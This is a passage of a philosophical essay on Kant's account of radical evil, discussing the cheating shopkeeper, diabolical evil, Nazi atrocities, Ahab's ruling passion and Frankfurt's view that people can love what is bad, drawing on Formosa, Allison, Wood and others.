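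Kant makes the same point about truthfulness. A man may adopt a principle of never lying because it saves him the worry of keeping his lies consistent and the danger of being "entangled by their serpent coils". His actions are then lawful, although they come from an evil maxim (6:36-37). He uses reason to organise his desires into a plan for his own happiness. The plan may be excellent, and by the instrumental standard there is nothing wrong with him. Kant objects that he puts his pursuit of happiness above the moral law, which ought to govern it.

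On Kant's account, the second shopkeeper also gives honesty some weight for its own sake. If two wholesalers offer him the same sugar at the same price, and he knows that one of them stole it, he will buy from the other. Kant thought that every human wrongdoer resembles the shopkeeper in this respect, and that even the most wicked person does not rebelliously renounce the moral law (6:36). This is a strong claim about everyone, and the shopkeeper's choice would not confirm it even in his own case, because a man with no regard for honesty might avoid the stolen sugar for fear of the police.

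Kant distrusted a clear conscience because the fault may never show. He wrote that many people think they are good, and take credit for it, when they have merely been lucky that their temperament, upbringing and circumstances kept temptation away (6:38). The second shopkeeper might sincerely believe he is a man of principle until the stranger walks in.

The spectacle-seeker, who burns the library for the sake of the flames, is evil in the same way as the second shopkeeper. On Kant's account, he is evil because he makes his obedience to the moral law depend on his own satisfaction. That reason holds whether his final goal is a harmless blaze or the destruction of something precious.

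### Innate and yet chosen

Kant called this evil *radical* because it corrupts the root of all a person's maxims (6:37). He also called it innate but insisted that each person has brought it on himself (6:32), which seems contradictory because nobody chooses what he is born with.

Kant used "innate" to mean that people do not acquire the propensity at any particular time. It is already there the first time they use their freedom, so we represent it as present from birth, but birth does not cause it (6:22, 6:25). He ridiculed the idea that we inherit evil from Adam and Eve, joking that a university's medical faculty would treat the inheritance like a tapeworm and its law faculty like a debt on an estate (6:40). He held that we must judge every evil act as if the person had come to it straight from a state of innocence, whatever their past (6:41).

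The propensity also has to be chosen, because otherwise nobody would be to blame for it. Kant distinguished two senses of "act" (6:31). In the first sense, an act is something a person does at a particular time, such as overcharging a customer. In the second, it is adopting the supreme maxim behind all such choices, which does not happen at any point in time.

Formosa offers a more modest reading of this undated choice, which can sound like mythology. A man called Matthew buys nails to mend a roof, because he wants to build a house, because he wants shelter for the winter. He may never have thought through these steps, but buying the nails makes sense only if we suppose that he is committed to them. Similarly, if we keep asking why the shopkeeper overcharged the stranger, we reach a ranking of money above honesty, though he may never have consciously decided on it. On this reading, "at birth"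 means at the birth of a person's freedom, which Formosa says Kant put at around the twentieth year.

Yuan (2025), in *Kant's Idealized Imputation of the Propensity to Evil in Religion*, takes "innate" more literally. He relies on Kant's comparison with alcohol. People who have never tasted it have no craving for it, but they may have a propensity that becomes a craving once they try it. Yuan argues that the propensity to evil is likewise only the possibility of an inclination, which people are free to suppress or encourage. This reading makes it much easier to understand how evil could be innate. But it is harder to reconcile with Kant's statement that the propensity is itself an act for which people are to blame, since someone merely born with a possibility has not yet done anything.

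Kant thought that nobody can know why a person adopts an evil supreme maxim. If we explained the choice by a natural impulse, it would not be free. If we explained it by a further maxim, we would have to ask why the person adopted that one, and so on without end (6:21). Formosa replies that the series stops at a maxim that ranks the two kinds of incentive in every situation, because no maxim could be more general. But he agrees that nothing further can explain why a person chose it. The choice of a good supreme maxim would be just as inexplicable.

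Kant therefore explained what it is to choose evil freely more clearly than why anybody does it. He admitted that, because our original predisposition is to good, we can conceive of no ground from which moral evil could first have come (6:43). This admission is awkward because he also held that the moral law is a law of reason. Together, the two claims imply that all reasoning beings have a decisive reason to put the law first, and that some put it second for no reason that anyone can find.

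Kant thought evil people must be able to become better, because they ought to. Gradually improving their habits would not be enough, since a liar may become truthful for the sake of his reputation without changing his maxim. Kant thought a person has to reverse the order of his incentives in a single decision, and then spend the rest of his life bringing his conduct into line with it (6:47-48).

### Whether everyone is evil

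Kant claimed that the propensity to evil exists in every human being, "even the best" (6:32). He gave conflicting accounts of his evidence. He first said that a formal proof is unnecessary because experience supplies so many terrible examples (6:32-33). He cited travellers' reports of pointless massacres in the Pacific and North America, then the vices of civilised people, who hate people they owe favours to and are not altogether sorry when their best friends suffer. Yet in a later note he said that the proper proof lay in the previous section and that the examples only confirmed it (6:39). That section describes the three degrees of evil and contains no obvious proof.

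Formosa reconstructs part of the missing argument. A person's more specific maxims depend for their justification on more general ones, and ultimately on a supreme maxim that puts either morality or self-love first. A supreme maxim that always put morality first could not justify a maxim of overcharging strangers. So anyone who has even one evil maxim must have an evil supreme maxim. (The reverse does not hold, because a person with an evil supreme maxim can still adopt particular maxims out of respect for the law.)

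This argument assumes that people's specific maxims agree with their most general ones. But the frail shopkeeper might be inconsistent. He could be committed to putting morality first and still adopt a maxim that conflicts with that commitment, just as a man can intend to burn down a library without intending to buy the petrol he needs. Formosa would say that the shopkeeper gave up his commitment when he adopted the conflicting maxim. But the man who doesn't intend to buy petrol hasn't obviously given up his plan, and it isn't clear why the shopkeeper's case is different.

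Even if the argument works, it shows only that wrongdoers have an evil supreme maxim. To reach Kant's conclusion, we would also have to show that everybody has one, and scholars disagree about whether this is possible or even necessary.

Allison accepts that observation can prove only that evil is widespread. But he argues that human beings cannot help having happiness as an end, so they consider self-love even when they put duty first, and therefore cannot have a perfectly good disposition. Formosa answers that this standard is too high. A being that never felt tempted would be holy, but human beings can feel temptation and still have a good disposition, as long as they never adopt it as their maxim. This seems right, and Kant wrote that the inclinations only make it harder to carry out good maxims, while true evil lies in not willing to resist those inclinations.

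Allen Wood called it "wildly implausible" that anyone could infer the corruption of the whole species from a single act. He thought evil comes from society, where people compare themselves with their neighbours and compete for status. Kant had called this tendency unsociable sociability, because people seek company and then try to outdo one another. Formosa replies that Kant infers from a single act only that the person who performed it is corrupt. He adds that rivalry explains why people are so often tempted and why they give in for so little, but not why they are willing to put status before the moral law at all.

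Merritt reports that Seiriol Morgan took Kant to claim that evil is necessary in human beings. Morgan thought this claim needed a proof independent of experience, which Kant failed to supply. Merritt thinks the search for this proof rests on a misunderstanding. Kant expressly denied that evil follows from the concept of a human being, because it would then be necessary (6:32). She reads him as describing the species, as when we say that human beings walk on two legs, which is true even if some do not. On her account, by the time people can reason, they have had years of practice in acting from self-love but none in acting from respect for the moral law, which requires reason. Evil is therefore inevitable at a certain stage of growing up, though not strictly necessary.

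Merritt's reading explains why evil is so common without making it part of the definition of a human being. But she also writes that a person who has just come into the use of reason is not developmentally prepared to choose otherwise. If so, it is hard to see how the choice can be culpable, at least for anyone who agrees with Kant that people are obligated to do only what they are able to do.

Yuan instead argues that radical evil is a postulate, something people must assume when they judge themselves before their own conscience. Chemists never find perfectly pure water, but they need the idea of it to analyse the water they do find. Similarly, someone who examines his conscience needs the idea of an observer who sees every hidden motive and excuses nothing. Kant did say that the doctrine of innate evil makes no difference to people's duties, and that its use lies in moral training, which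 must begin by assuming that the will is already corrupt (6:50-51). This may well explain why he wanted the doctrine, but it doesn't give anyone grounds for believing that it is true of every person, just as a doctor's prudent assumption that all blood samples are infectious doesn't show that they are.

Formosa offers Socrates and Thomas More as possible exceptions, since both chose to die rather than do what they thought wrong. These cases are not conclusive, because a person can die for a principle and still act partly from pride. Kant himself remarked that warriors value honour above life itself (6:33). But he has no way of showing that Socrates and More *did* act from pride. He quoted a member of the British Parliament who said that every man has his price, and added only that *if* this is true, then nobody is righteous (6:38-39). The universal claim therefore remains unproved, but one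 agent who freely put something else before morality would be enough to show that a rational agent can do so.

### Whether Kant leaves room for free wrongdoing

Sidgwick's 1888 objection that Kant's theory makes it impossible to do wrong freely depends on distinguishing two senses of "freedom". In what Sidgwick called the good or rational sense, a person is free to the extent that he acts as reason directs. In the neutral sense, he is free when he can choose either good or evil. Sidgwick thought Kant switched between these senses without noticing. Kant used the rational sense when he argued that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, and the neutral sense when he blamed people for their crimes. If the shopkeeper is free only in the rational sense, he was not free when he cheated the stranger. If he is free in the neutral sense, we can blame him, but we can't infer from his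 freedom that he follows the moral law.

Kant's fullest answer comes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:226-227) and relies on his distinction between the lawgiving will and the power of choice. The lawgiving will gives laws but does not perform actions, so it makes no sense to call it free or unfree. Only the power of choice is free. Formosa adds that a person who adopts an evil maxim chooses freely but does not act *autonomously*, in Kant's technical sense, because he does not act on a law that his own reason gives.

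So far this gives Sidgwick the distinction he wanted between two kinds of freedom. But in the same passage Kant refused to define freedom of choice as the ability to choose for or against the law, though he granted that people often choose against it. He held that only the capacity to follow reason's law is an ability, and that the possibility of departing from it is an inability. We might compare this to arithmetic, where people who can add also make mistakes, but nobody would define the ability to add as the ability to get sums either right or wrong.

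The comparison helps to explain why Kant rejected the neutral definition, but it also invites a new objection. Someone who gets a sum wrong usually does so by accident, and people do not normally blame him for it, whereas the shopkeeper gets the price wrong on purpose. Kant can reply that the shopkeeper is responsible because he had the ability to be honest and did not use it. But Kant admitted that we cannot understand how a rational being can choose against its own lawgiving reason. His theory allows for free wrongdoing without contradicting itself, but it does not explain what most puzzled Sidgwick.

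Kahn's *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* presents a different difficulty, concerning two claims that modern Kantians have made popular. The first is Korsgaard's strong version of the guise of the good, on which rational agents always take their ends to be justified and permissible. The second is Barbara Herman's claim, in a 1981 article on the motive of duty, that it is no accident when a person who acts from duty does the right thing. Sympathy, she argued, can instead lead someone to help a thief with a heavy load. Kahn takes Herman's claim to imply that the motive of duty never leads anyone to act wrongly.

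Kahn argues that these claims together make evil impossible. On Korsgaard's thesis, mistakes are the only source of wrongdoing, and Herman's condition implies that people guided by duty do not make mistakes, so the shopkeeper's conduct cannot be explained.

The two claims may conflict less directly than this. Korsgaard usually explains wrongdoing by self-deception. A man who has talked himself into believing that strangers deserve to pay more thinks his conduct is permissible, but duty probably isn't guiding him, and if it isn't, Herman's condition doesn't apply to him. Kant also wrote that people deceive themselves about their own dispositions (6:38). Still, self-deception cannot account for the more common case of a shopkeeper who admits that he is cheating and does it anyway.

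Kahn maintains that Kant held neither claim, and does not direct the argument against him. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that people can be wrong about whether something is their duty, so a person could do wrong from the motive of duty. He also wrote that when we say someone has no conscience, we mean that he pays no attention to its verdict (6:400-401). Such a person knows what he ought to do and does something else. An unpublished note from the 1770s separates the same two faults. It attributes false moral judgements to the weakness of reason, and action against one's own judgement to reason's powerlessness over the inclinations. By the time of the *Religion*, Kant could no longer have described the second fault in quite that way, because inclinations do not overpower a free will. The evil maxim of the *Religion* requires knowing what one ought to do, since a person cannot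 rank the moral law below his own happiness unless he recognises it as a law.

### Whether all wrongdoing is equally evil

If every person's supreme maxim is either good or evil, and anyone with a single evil maxim is evil, then a man who tells a white lie seems to be as bad as a mass murderer. Formosa notes that Kant used "evil" for all immoral conduct, and suggests that "wrongdoing" would often convey Kant's meaning better. But changing the word does not solve the problem, because the liar and the murderer would still have the same supreme maxim.

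Kant distinguished degrees of guilt, calling the guilt of frailty and impurity unintentional and the guilt of wickedness deliberate (6:38). He also held that a person is either good or evil by the standard of pure reason, but that people judging one another by what they observe may call someone partly good and partly bad (6:25, 6:39). Yuan shows that Kant used a graded standard in his lectures before the *Religion* and returned to it afterwards. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that a crime is more blameworthy when it would have been easy to resist and the duty was serious, and that it matters whether the person acted in agitation or with cool deliberation (6:228).

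By these standards, someone who commits perjury because a tyrant threatens to roast him alive in a bronze bull is far less guilty than the shopkeeper who cheats a stranger for £5. Both have put something before the moral law, but the perjurer faced an appalling threat, while the shopkeeper could easily have charged the right price. Two people who share a supreme maxim can also differ in their more specific maxims. The shopkeeper may be willing to cheat for money but not to kill for it, while a poisoner is willing to do both.

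Kant's strict standard does not measure how bad a person is. It tests only whether any temptation would make someone give up his duty, and two people with the same result may differ enormously in what they would do, to whom, and how much temptation it would take.

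## Whether anyone can will evil because it is evil

The people in Kant's account of radical evil do wrong for the sake of something else, such as money, safety or the sight of flames. A diabolical arsonist, by contrast, would burn a library because burning it is wrong. Kant denied that any human being is like this. He wrote that human depravity is not a disposition "to adopt evil as evil into our maxim as our incentives", since that would be diabolical (6:37).

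Kant's denial that anyone can will evil because it is evil is narrower than it sounds. Merritt points out that the English word "evil" is related to the German *Übel*, which Kant used for something disagreeable in a person's condition, such as pain. In the *Religion* he is writing about *Böse*, the moral badness of a person. Gibbard's Caligula wants other people's pain for its own sake, so he wants *Übel*. To be diabolical, he would have to torture people because torturing them is wrong. Kant's denial therefore does not exclude Caligula, although his final goal is as bad as any.

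### The argument at 6:35

Kant gave his reasons while looking for the source of human evil. He thought that the senses and inclinations were too little to explain it, because a being with nothing else would be an animal, and animals are not evil. A corrupt reason would be too much. His argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. A free being is a kind of cause, and every cause works according to some law.
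2. Natural laws do not determine a free being's choices, so the only law left for it is the moral law.
3. If its reason could throw off the moral law, it would be a cause that worked without any law.
4. That is a contradiction, so no free being's reason can cancel the authority of the moral law.
5. A will cannot act without an incentive. In a being whose reason was itself evil, "opposition to the law would itself be set up as an incentive", and the being would be a devil. This description does not fit human beings.

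The first four steps rely on the reciprocity thesis, the claim that freedom and the moral law imply each other, and they share its weakness. Even if a free being needs some principle, that principle may not be the moral law. If the steps are sound, they still show only that a free being's reason always acknowledges the moral law. The diabolical arsonist can agree with that and still do evil because it is evil, just as a soldier may accept that his officer has the right to give him an order and disobey it only because it is an order.

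In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant described a criminal of this sort, who rejects the authority of the law although he cannot deny its validity before his own reason (6:320). Kant called this the idea of extreme evil and thought human beings were incapable of it. But if Kant could describe it without contradicting himself, the contradiction in step 4 cannot explain why they are incapable of it.

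### Three kinds of devil

Formosa clears up much of the difficulty by showing that Kant used the word "devil" for three different beings.

A being with an *evil reason* would have a corrupt lawgiving will, which would prescribe evil to everyone as a valid law. This is the devil of 6:35, and Kant thought no free being, human or not, could be one. We can use reason to work out the most efficient way to torture somebody, but on Kant's view reason cannot make torture a law for everybody. Formosa thinks that only a being that can formulate moral imperatives can deliberate at all, so he concludes that such a devil would be neither free nor blameworthy. He admits that this will make little sense to people who agree with Hume about what reason can do.

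A *rational amoralist*, whom morality hardly moves, has a sound lawgiving will but a corrupt power of choice. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant described a nation of such beings and called them devils. He thought they were possible, and according to Formosa they differ from the rest of us only in degree, since radical evil corrupts everyone's power of choice. They are not diabolical in the strict sense, because the wrongness of an act does not attract them.

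A being with a *diabolical disposition* would do only evil and feel no conflict about it. Kant described such a devil in lectures from 1793, saying that it does evil "without struggle or inducement". He thought that we can conceive of this being but that no human could become one, just as no human could become holy, since even the best people have desires that may conflict with the moral law. Even the worst people still have reason and natural desires, so they can be tempted to do right or to look after their own happiness, whereas a devil would never feel either temptation.

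The comparison with holiness is convincing, but it concerns a person's whole disposition. Kant thought that people who are not holy can still do their duty for duty's sake. Similarly, people without a diabolical disposition might sometimes do wrong for wrong's sake. Formosa concludes that Kant's theory allows for such acts. But Kant wrote that even the most wicked person does not repudiate the moral law like a rebel "under any maxim whatsoever" (6:36), which seems to cover single maxims as well as dispositions. It is therefore safer to say that a Kantian could accept such acts than that Kant did.

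### Whether Auschwitz refutes Kant

Several philosophers have thought that the twentieth century proved Kant wrong to deny that humans can have a diabolical will. Robert Louden answers them in a chapter of Anderson-Gold and Muchnik's *Kant's Anatomy of Evil* (2010). The best-known of these critics, John Silber, argued in 1960 that Kant's denial reveals the limits of his theory, not those of human beings. Silber considered "man's free power to reject the law in defiance" an obvious fact of experience. In "Kant at Auschwitz" (1991), he wrote that Kant could not make sense of the death camps, because for Kant a wicked man merely sets morality aside when it gets in the way of his natural desires.

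Richard Bernstein made a related complaint in *Radical Evil* (2002). He thought Kant recognised too few motives, and that self-love could hardly explain fanatics and terrorists who sacrifice themselves for a cause.

Claudia Card points out that, for Kant, a good will is committed to duty as such, but an evil will is committed to self-interest and not to wrongdoing as such. Card thinks diabolical evil is real, but she defines it by the harm a person is willing to inflict, whatever the reason. Because she thinks Kant's theory neglects harm, she would add a concept of radical harm, which would include destroying a person's capacity to act as a moral agent. The addition would improve the theory, but it does not bear on whether anyone wills evil because it is evil, since people can do enormous harm for ordinary reasons.

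Henry Allison replied to Silber that Kant's denial is a claim about what makes people accountable, not about psychology. On this reading, if the moral law had no hold on a man, he might be as dangerous as a tiger, but he would be no more guilty than one. Louden agrees, and adds that calling mass murderers devils in Kant's sense would excuse them. He quotes a 1946 letter in which the philosopher Karl Jaspers warned his former student Hannah Arendt against lending the Nazis a "satanic greatness", remarking that bacteria can wipe out nations and are still only bacteria.

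Allen Wood's reply is that competition for status lets us understand evil without a diabolical motive.

Allison's reply succeeds against the claim that the worst criminals have no access to the moral law. But Silber's defiant criminal knows the law perfectly well, which seems enough to make him accountable. Being tempted by an act because it is forbidden does not make him less so. Silber's question is therefore still a good one, even if Auschwitz is a doubtful example.

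Two philosophers have argued more directly that the Nazis did evil for its own sake. Emil Fackenheim described the Holocaust as murder for the sake of murder. Berel Lang claimed that the Nazis carried out the genocide at least partly because it was wrong, and he cited signs of shame and inventiveness in how they did it. Formosa answers that shame may show that they knew they were doing wrong, but not that they did it for that reason. He thinks hatred, old grievances, ambition and a racist ideology are enough to explain the decision. He also argues that spite against morality could not have sustained a campaign that needed many thousands of people for years. Those people needed a story that seemed to justify their actions, even if it was not very plausible. This seems right, and it means many of them resembled the zealot more than the diabolical arsonist.

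A more recent defence of Kant explains the exclusion by the limits of human knowledge. People are aware of the moral law but cannot find out where it ultimately comes from, so they can always quibble about it. Kant retold the story of the Fall in this way (6:42). The first man looked for other incentives, began to doubt whether the command was really so strict, and talked himself into obeying it only when it served his purposes. A being that knew the law came from God could not quibble and could only obey or rebel. On this account, rebellion requires knowledge that human beings lack, so no crime in history could show that a human being had rebelled.

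This fits Kant's retelling well, but it protects his denial by reserving the word "rebellion" for beings unlike us. Silber could give up the word and ask whether people ever break the law out of hostility to it. Besides, people who do wrong do not always quibble. Formosa describes a thief who accepts that nobody should steal and would feel wronged if someone stole from him, but steals anyway because he cares more about the money. He does not tell himself that he deserves it. If he can knowingly break the law for money without deceiving himself, it is unclear why not knowing where the law comes from should prevent someone else from knowingly breaking it out of spite.

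### Hatred of the moral law

Whether an act's wrongness could attract anyone also depends on what moral judgements are. Formosa summarises Irit Samet-Porat's "Satanic Motivations" (2007), which compares several views. Emotivists hold that to call an act wrong is to express a feeling of disapproval. If being attracted to an act is a way of approving of it, nobody can sincerely call an act wrong and be attracted to it for that reason. Externalists can allow this attraction, because they do not think that judging an act wrong has to motivate anyone against it. Kant was an internalist, but this does not commit him to ruling out the diabolical arsonist, because internalism requires only that the judgement give a person some motive against the act. The same judgement may also give him a motive for it.

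(The argument about emotivism is perhaps too quick. A smoker can disapprove of his own craving while he has it, so attraction and approval can come apart.)

Formosa uses Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* to explain where the contrary motive could come from. To do evil for evil's sake, in his sense, a person must be moved by the mere awareness that the moral law forbids the act, and not by a desire he already had. This excludes the sadist, who wants pleasure, and the racist, who acts on his ideology. His explanation has five steps:

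1. Awareness of the moral law produces respect for it. Respect differs from other feelings because it follows this awareness and does not come from an earlier desire.
2. The same awareness is painful, because the law forbids some of what a person wants.
3. Some people also have what Kant called self-conceit, which means that they treat their own self-love as if it were a law. The moral law allows no rival, so awareness of it humiliates them.
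4. Humiliation can turn into resentment, and then into hatred of the law itself.
5. A person can act on this hatred just as he can act on respect. He then breaks the law to spite it, even if he loses everything else he wants.

Kant supplied the first three steps, and Formosa added the last two. Suppose the arsonist regards his own wishes as the highest authority. He cannot stop thinking that he ought to leave the library alone, and he cannot bear being under any such obligation. So he burns it down, although he used to enjoy reading there.

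Formosa also mentions that people can be attracted to something because it is forbidden. The French writer Georges Bataille thought that people are always tempted to knock down a barrier, and that some do evil because they find it thrilling that it is evil. Edgar Allan Poe wrote of a "spirit of perverseness", and Dostoevsky's narrator in *Notes from Underground* remarks that it is sometimes very pleasant to smash things.

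Wood objected to views of this kind in *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999). He argued that if the morality of an act gave people an incentive to do it and, in the same way, an incentive not to do it, their moral condition would be incoherent and nobody could hold them responsible. Formosa replies that the law produces respect and humiliation for different reasons. A person respects the law because he recognises that it is valid for everyone, and it humiliates him because he thought too highly of himself. A pianist may likewise respect her teacher's judgement because it is accurate, and hate it because it has made her realise that she is not a genius. Her attitudes conflict but are not incoherent, and she is responsible for how she treats her teacher.

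This answers Wood, but the comparison between hatred and respect is not exact. On Kant's view, any human being who is aware of the law feels respect for it, but only someone who already has self-conceit would hate it. It may therefore seem that the arsonist is only protecting his pride, and doing wrong as a means to that. Velleman made the same complaint about Anscombe's Satan, who wanted liberty and glory.

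We can defend Formosa by distinguishing the cause of a motive from its object. Hormones may help to cause a mother's love, but she does not love her baby for the sake of her hormones. Similarly, pride may cause the arsonist to hate the moral law, but his goal is to violate it. This defence does not help with forbidden fruit. If a man steals for the thrill, and would be just as happy with a drug that gave him the same thrill, his final goal is excitement, and the wrongness of stealing is only a means to it.

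Formosa claims only to have shown that Kant's theory does not rule out such acts, though he thinks it very likely that some people have committed them. He regards them as futile, because a conceited man wants to satisfy his desires, and spiting the law may mean giving them all up. They remind him more of vandalism, or of Augustine's theft of the pears, than of a long campaign. If Formosa is right, the diabolical arsonist probably exists, but he is rare and not the most dangerous of the four.

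### Ahab and the ruling passion

A person can pursue a terrible end for its own sake without caring whether it is evil. Kant describes such people in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), which distinguishes passions from affects. An affect, such as anger, comes on suddenly and makes it hard to think, whereas a passion, such as hatred, develops slowly and leaves a person able to reason calmly about how to satisfy it. Someone with such a passion indulges one inclination and leaves all his others "in the shade". The stronger the passion, the more has to be at stake before he will consider anything else, and at the extreme he will consider nothing else.

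In his lectures on ethics, Kant said that an envious man wants to be the only happy person and would like to wipe out happiness throughout the world. He compared this man to the devil. But the envious man wants other people to be miserable, and the wrongness of this is not his reason for wanting it. If somebody persuaded him that it was his duty to make people miserable, he would carry on with an easier conscience, whereas the diabolical arsonist would lose interest in arson if he came to believe it was his duty.

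An idea can become a passion too. Kant's example is a man who has suffered an injustice. His desire for justice turns into a passion for revenge, and he will ruin himself to keep his enemy from escaping.

Formosa's main example is Captain Ahab in Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick* (1851), who sails round the world to kill the white whale that took his leg. Ahab says, "all my means are sane, my motive and my object mad". He commands his ship skilfully and wins the crew over to his purpose. After two disastrous attempts, his first mate, Starbuck, makes him see that the only thing in favour of a third is his need for vengeance. Ahab tries again and dies with all but one of his crew.

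Whether Ahab is irrational depends on what else he cares about. If he still wants to live and to bring his men home, but has stopped taking these ends into account, he fails by his own standards. Kant objects to passions in general because they blind people to their other interests in this way. But if killing the whale matters more to Ahab than everything else combined, his attitudes are coherent. Someone who still agrees that his object is mad must be judging the end itself, which Hume thought reason could not do.

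Formosa sees a similarity with Hitler. Arendt noted that near the end of the war, when trains were scarce, Hitler used them to carry Jews to their deaths instead of supplies to his troops. This choice was foolish if his overriding aim was to win the war, but not if it was to destroy the Jews. Good instrumental reasoning can therefore make a person with a bad enough end more dangerous, and appeals to his own safety may have no effect on him.

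Heinrich Himmler and the SS took pride in overcoming their pity for their victims. Kant measured virtue by how much resistance a person overcomes to do his duty, and Formosa suggests measuring vice the same way. The most vicious person would then be one who does evil on principle, against his own sympathies and interests. This explains why Himmler's pride is especially horrible. But it also implies that a murderer who felt no pity would, other things being equal, be less vicious than one who felt some and suppressed it, which is hard to believe.

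People like Himmler may not experience their goal as a desire. Kant wrote that passions can lead a person to mistake something subjective for something objective. In *‘Radical evil’ revived*, Staten reports a similar idea from the French philosopher Jacob Rogozinski, who argued that the Nazis turned a supposed law of biology into a law of conduct and wanted to be its obedient servants. Staten also recalls Arendt's observation that Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the camps, began as a strict Kantian and learned to replace the categorical imperative with Hitler's command.

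Formosa thinks that this is as close as a human can come to having an evil reason. He still locates the fault in the power of choice, because the fanatic has freely adopted a principle that his own reason could show him is unfit to be a law for everyone. That is probably true of most fanatics, who would not want others to treat them as they treat their victims. It is less clear that reason could show this to a fanatic who sincerely willed that others kill him too if he turned out to belong to the hated group. He makes no exception for himself, like the destroyer who is content to lose his own house.

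### How far "self-love" stretches

Kant held that evil people put self-love before the moral law, but Ahab seems to have little self-love. Arendt wrote to Jaspers in 1951 that the greatest evils no longer have anything to do with selfishness. Korsgaard, who usually sides with Kant, thought he was wrong to focus only on self-love, because evil takes other forms too.

Louden and Formosa reply that Kant used "self-love" for any principle that depends on what a particular person happens to want, as opposed to principles that hold for everyone. On their reading, he did not mean that every wrongdoer seeks his own advantage. Ahab and a terrorist who dies for his cause both act from self-love in this sense.

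Sharon Anderson-Gold uses "self-love" less broadly in her own chapter of Anderson-Gold and Muchnik's volume. She argues that people identify with groups, so their self-love extends to the group's standing. When groups compete for status, members of one may come to see another as a threat, and ordinary self-love can then lead them to take part in genocide. This explains how a man can give his life for his nation and still act from something like love of himself, but it doesn't explain Ahab, who sacrifices his own crew.

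The claim that all evil comes from self-love is false in the everyday sense of "self-love". It is true if self-love includes every motive other than morality, but almost by definition, because it then means only that wrongdoers put something before the moral law. This wide sense also leaves Kant's denial of a diabolical will with little to exclude. Hatred of the moral law is a feeling that some people happen to have, and nobody could make it a law for everyone, so a person who acted on it would also be acting from self-love. Kant allowed for only two incentives, morality and self-love, so in the wide sense human beings cannot have a third, diabolical incentive only because those two already cover every motive.

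The wide meaning still serves Kant's purpose of saying what all wrongdoers have in common. But it groups a shopkeeper who cheats a stranger for £5 with a captain who cares only about killing a whale, and it does not explain how either man came to care about what he cares about.

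## Frankfurt on loving what is bad

A central aim of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work was to explain how people come to care about particular things. He thought people get their final ends from what they love, and do not reason their way into loving anything. They can therefore come to love something dreadful without making a mistake in reasoning.

### From wanting to loving

Frankfurt's (2005) pair of lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, began with the human ability to step back from one's own mind. People have desires about their own desires. A man may notice that envy is driving him and wish that it weren't. Frankfurt thought that animals and small children lack this ability and act on their strongest impulse. They may still be intelligent. An insect that keeps dodging a man's hand adjusts its movements cleverly, but it does not deliberate, and in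 Frankfurt's strict sense it has no goals.

Even in a person, a desire creates a goal only if the person accepts the desire as his own, which Frankfurt called identifying with it. He imagined feeling, out of nowhere, a desire to kill the son he loved. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but the desire horrifies him, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting his conduct. Frankfurt concluded that killing his son is not one of his goals, and that he does not have even a weak reason to fire. The desire a person identifies with need not be good, so a father who welcomed the same desire would have his son's death as a goal.

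People accept many desires that do not matter to them. Someone may be willing to flick a crumb off the table but not mind if the desire to do so disappears. To care about something, in Frankfurt's sense, a person must also want to keep wanting it and be inclined to revive the desire if it fades.

Love is a special kind of caring in which the lover wants the thing he loves to exist and do well for its own sake. He treats its interests as his own, so he suffers when something harms it. He cannot start or stop loving it just by deciding to, and he will not accept a substitute. Someone who wants to help the sick can help any sick person, but a mother whose child is ill would not be satisfied with nursing another child. In *The Reasons of Love* (2009, first published in 2004), Frankfurt adds that people can love a country, a tradition or an ideal, and that a lover may even find what he loves distasteful,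 because what matters is how love directs his will.

Love also creates reasons. Bernard Williams discussed a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one of them. If the man looked for a principle that permits husbands to save their wives, Williams said, he would be having "one thought too many". Frankfurt sympathised, but pointed out that marriage is not enough, since the wife may recently have tried several times to murder her husband. But if the man loves her, her distress already gives him a powerful reason to save her, and he does not need a rule.

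### Love and the value of what we love

Frankfurt thought the essential connection between love and value is that things become valuable to us because we love them. Many people think we love things because we see something valuable in them, and he agreed that love can begin this way. But he had loved his own children before they were born, when he knew nothing about their merits. He suspected he would go on loving them even if they turned out to be "ferociously wicked", though he might regret it. He thought natural selection presumably explains why parents love their children, and that other loves have various causes that we understand poorly.

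If love does not require us to see value in a thing, we may be able to love what we know to be bad. Frankfurt wrote that a person can come to love something "despite recognizing that its inherent nature is actually and utterly bad". He called such love a misfortune, but wrote that "such things happen."

This passage is about what a person loves, which may be bad even if his goal is not. A woman who knows that her son is a murderer may still love him and want him to recover from pneumonia, and there is nothing bad about wanting that. But suppose a man loves a regime that he knows is cruel, and so wants it to flourish for its own sake. If crushing people is part of the regime's flourishing, then he wants something that is bad in itself. Love can therefore give somebody an intrinsically bad final goal, even if he sees how bad it is.

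The man who loves the regime satisfies the weak form of the guise of the good, because he sees the regime as valuable. But he sees it that way because he loves it, and he would have seen value in anything else he had come to love. On Frankfurt's account, Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud might first come to love the mud and then find it precious.

Soble (2005), in *Love and Value, Yet Again*, compares this with a puzzle that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, about whether God commands an act because it is right or the act is right because God commands it. If Melinda seems beautiful to her lover only because he loves her, it is hard to see why he loves her and not somebody else. Soble complains that Frankfurt nearly dismisses this question by mentioning natural causes. He also suggests applying the same account to hatred. If a man said he hated someone for no reason, and might hate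 them even if they were especially kind, we would think he was ill and try to help him get over his hatred.

Frankfurt held that love provides our final ends, but many terrible ends seem to come from hatred. Captain Ahab wants the whale dead, and it is strained to infer that he must love something. Revenge has no interests of its own, so it is a poor candidate for what he loves. It is simpler to say that hatred, like love, can fix on a particular object without the person choosing it, and can give him a final end. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, similarly asks why the explanation of our reasons should stop at love and not at habit, passion or the will to power. Even if Frankfurt gave love too large a role, he may still be right that people do not need reasons for their final ends.

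### Wicked and wholehearted

Frankfurt thought that a person who loves something but wishes he didn't is divided against himself, and he called someone with no such division *wholehearted*. According to Quinn, in a review also called *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt considered this important because a divided will defeats itself, much as a contradiction defeats a train of thought, while a person with an undivided will is free from obstruction within himself. Frankfurt even held that to be wholehearted is to love oneself.

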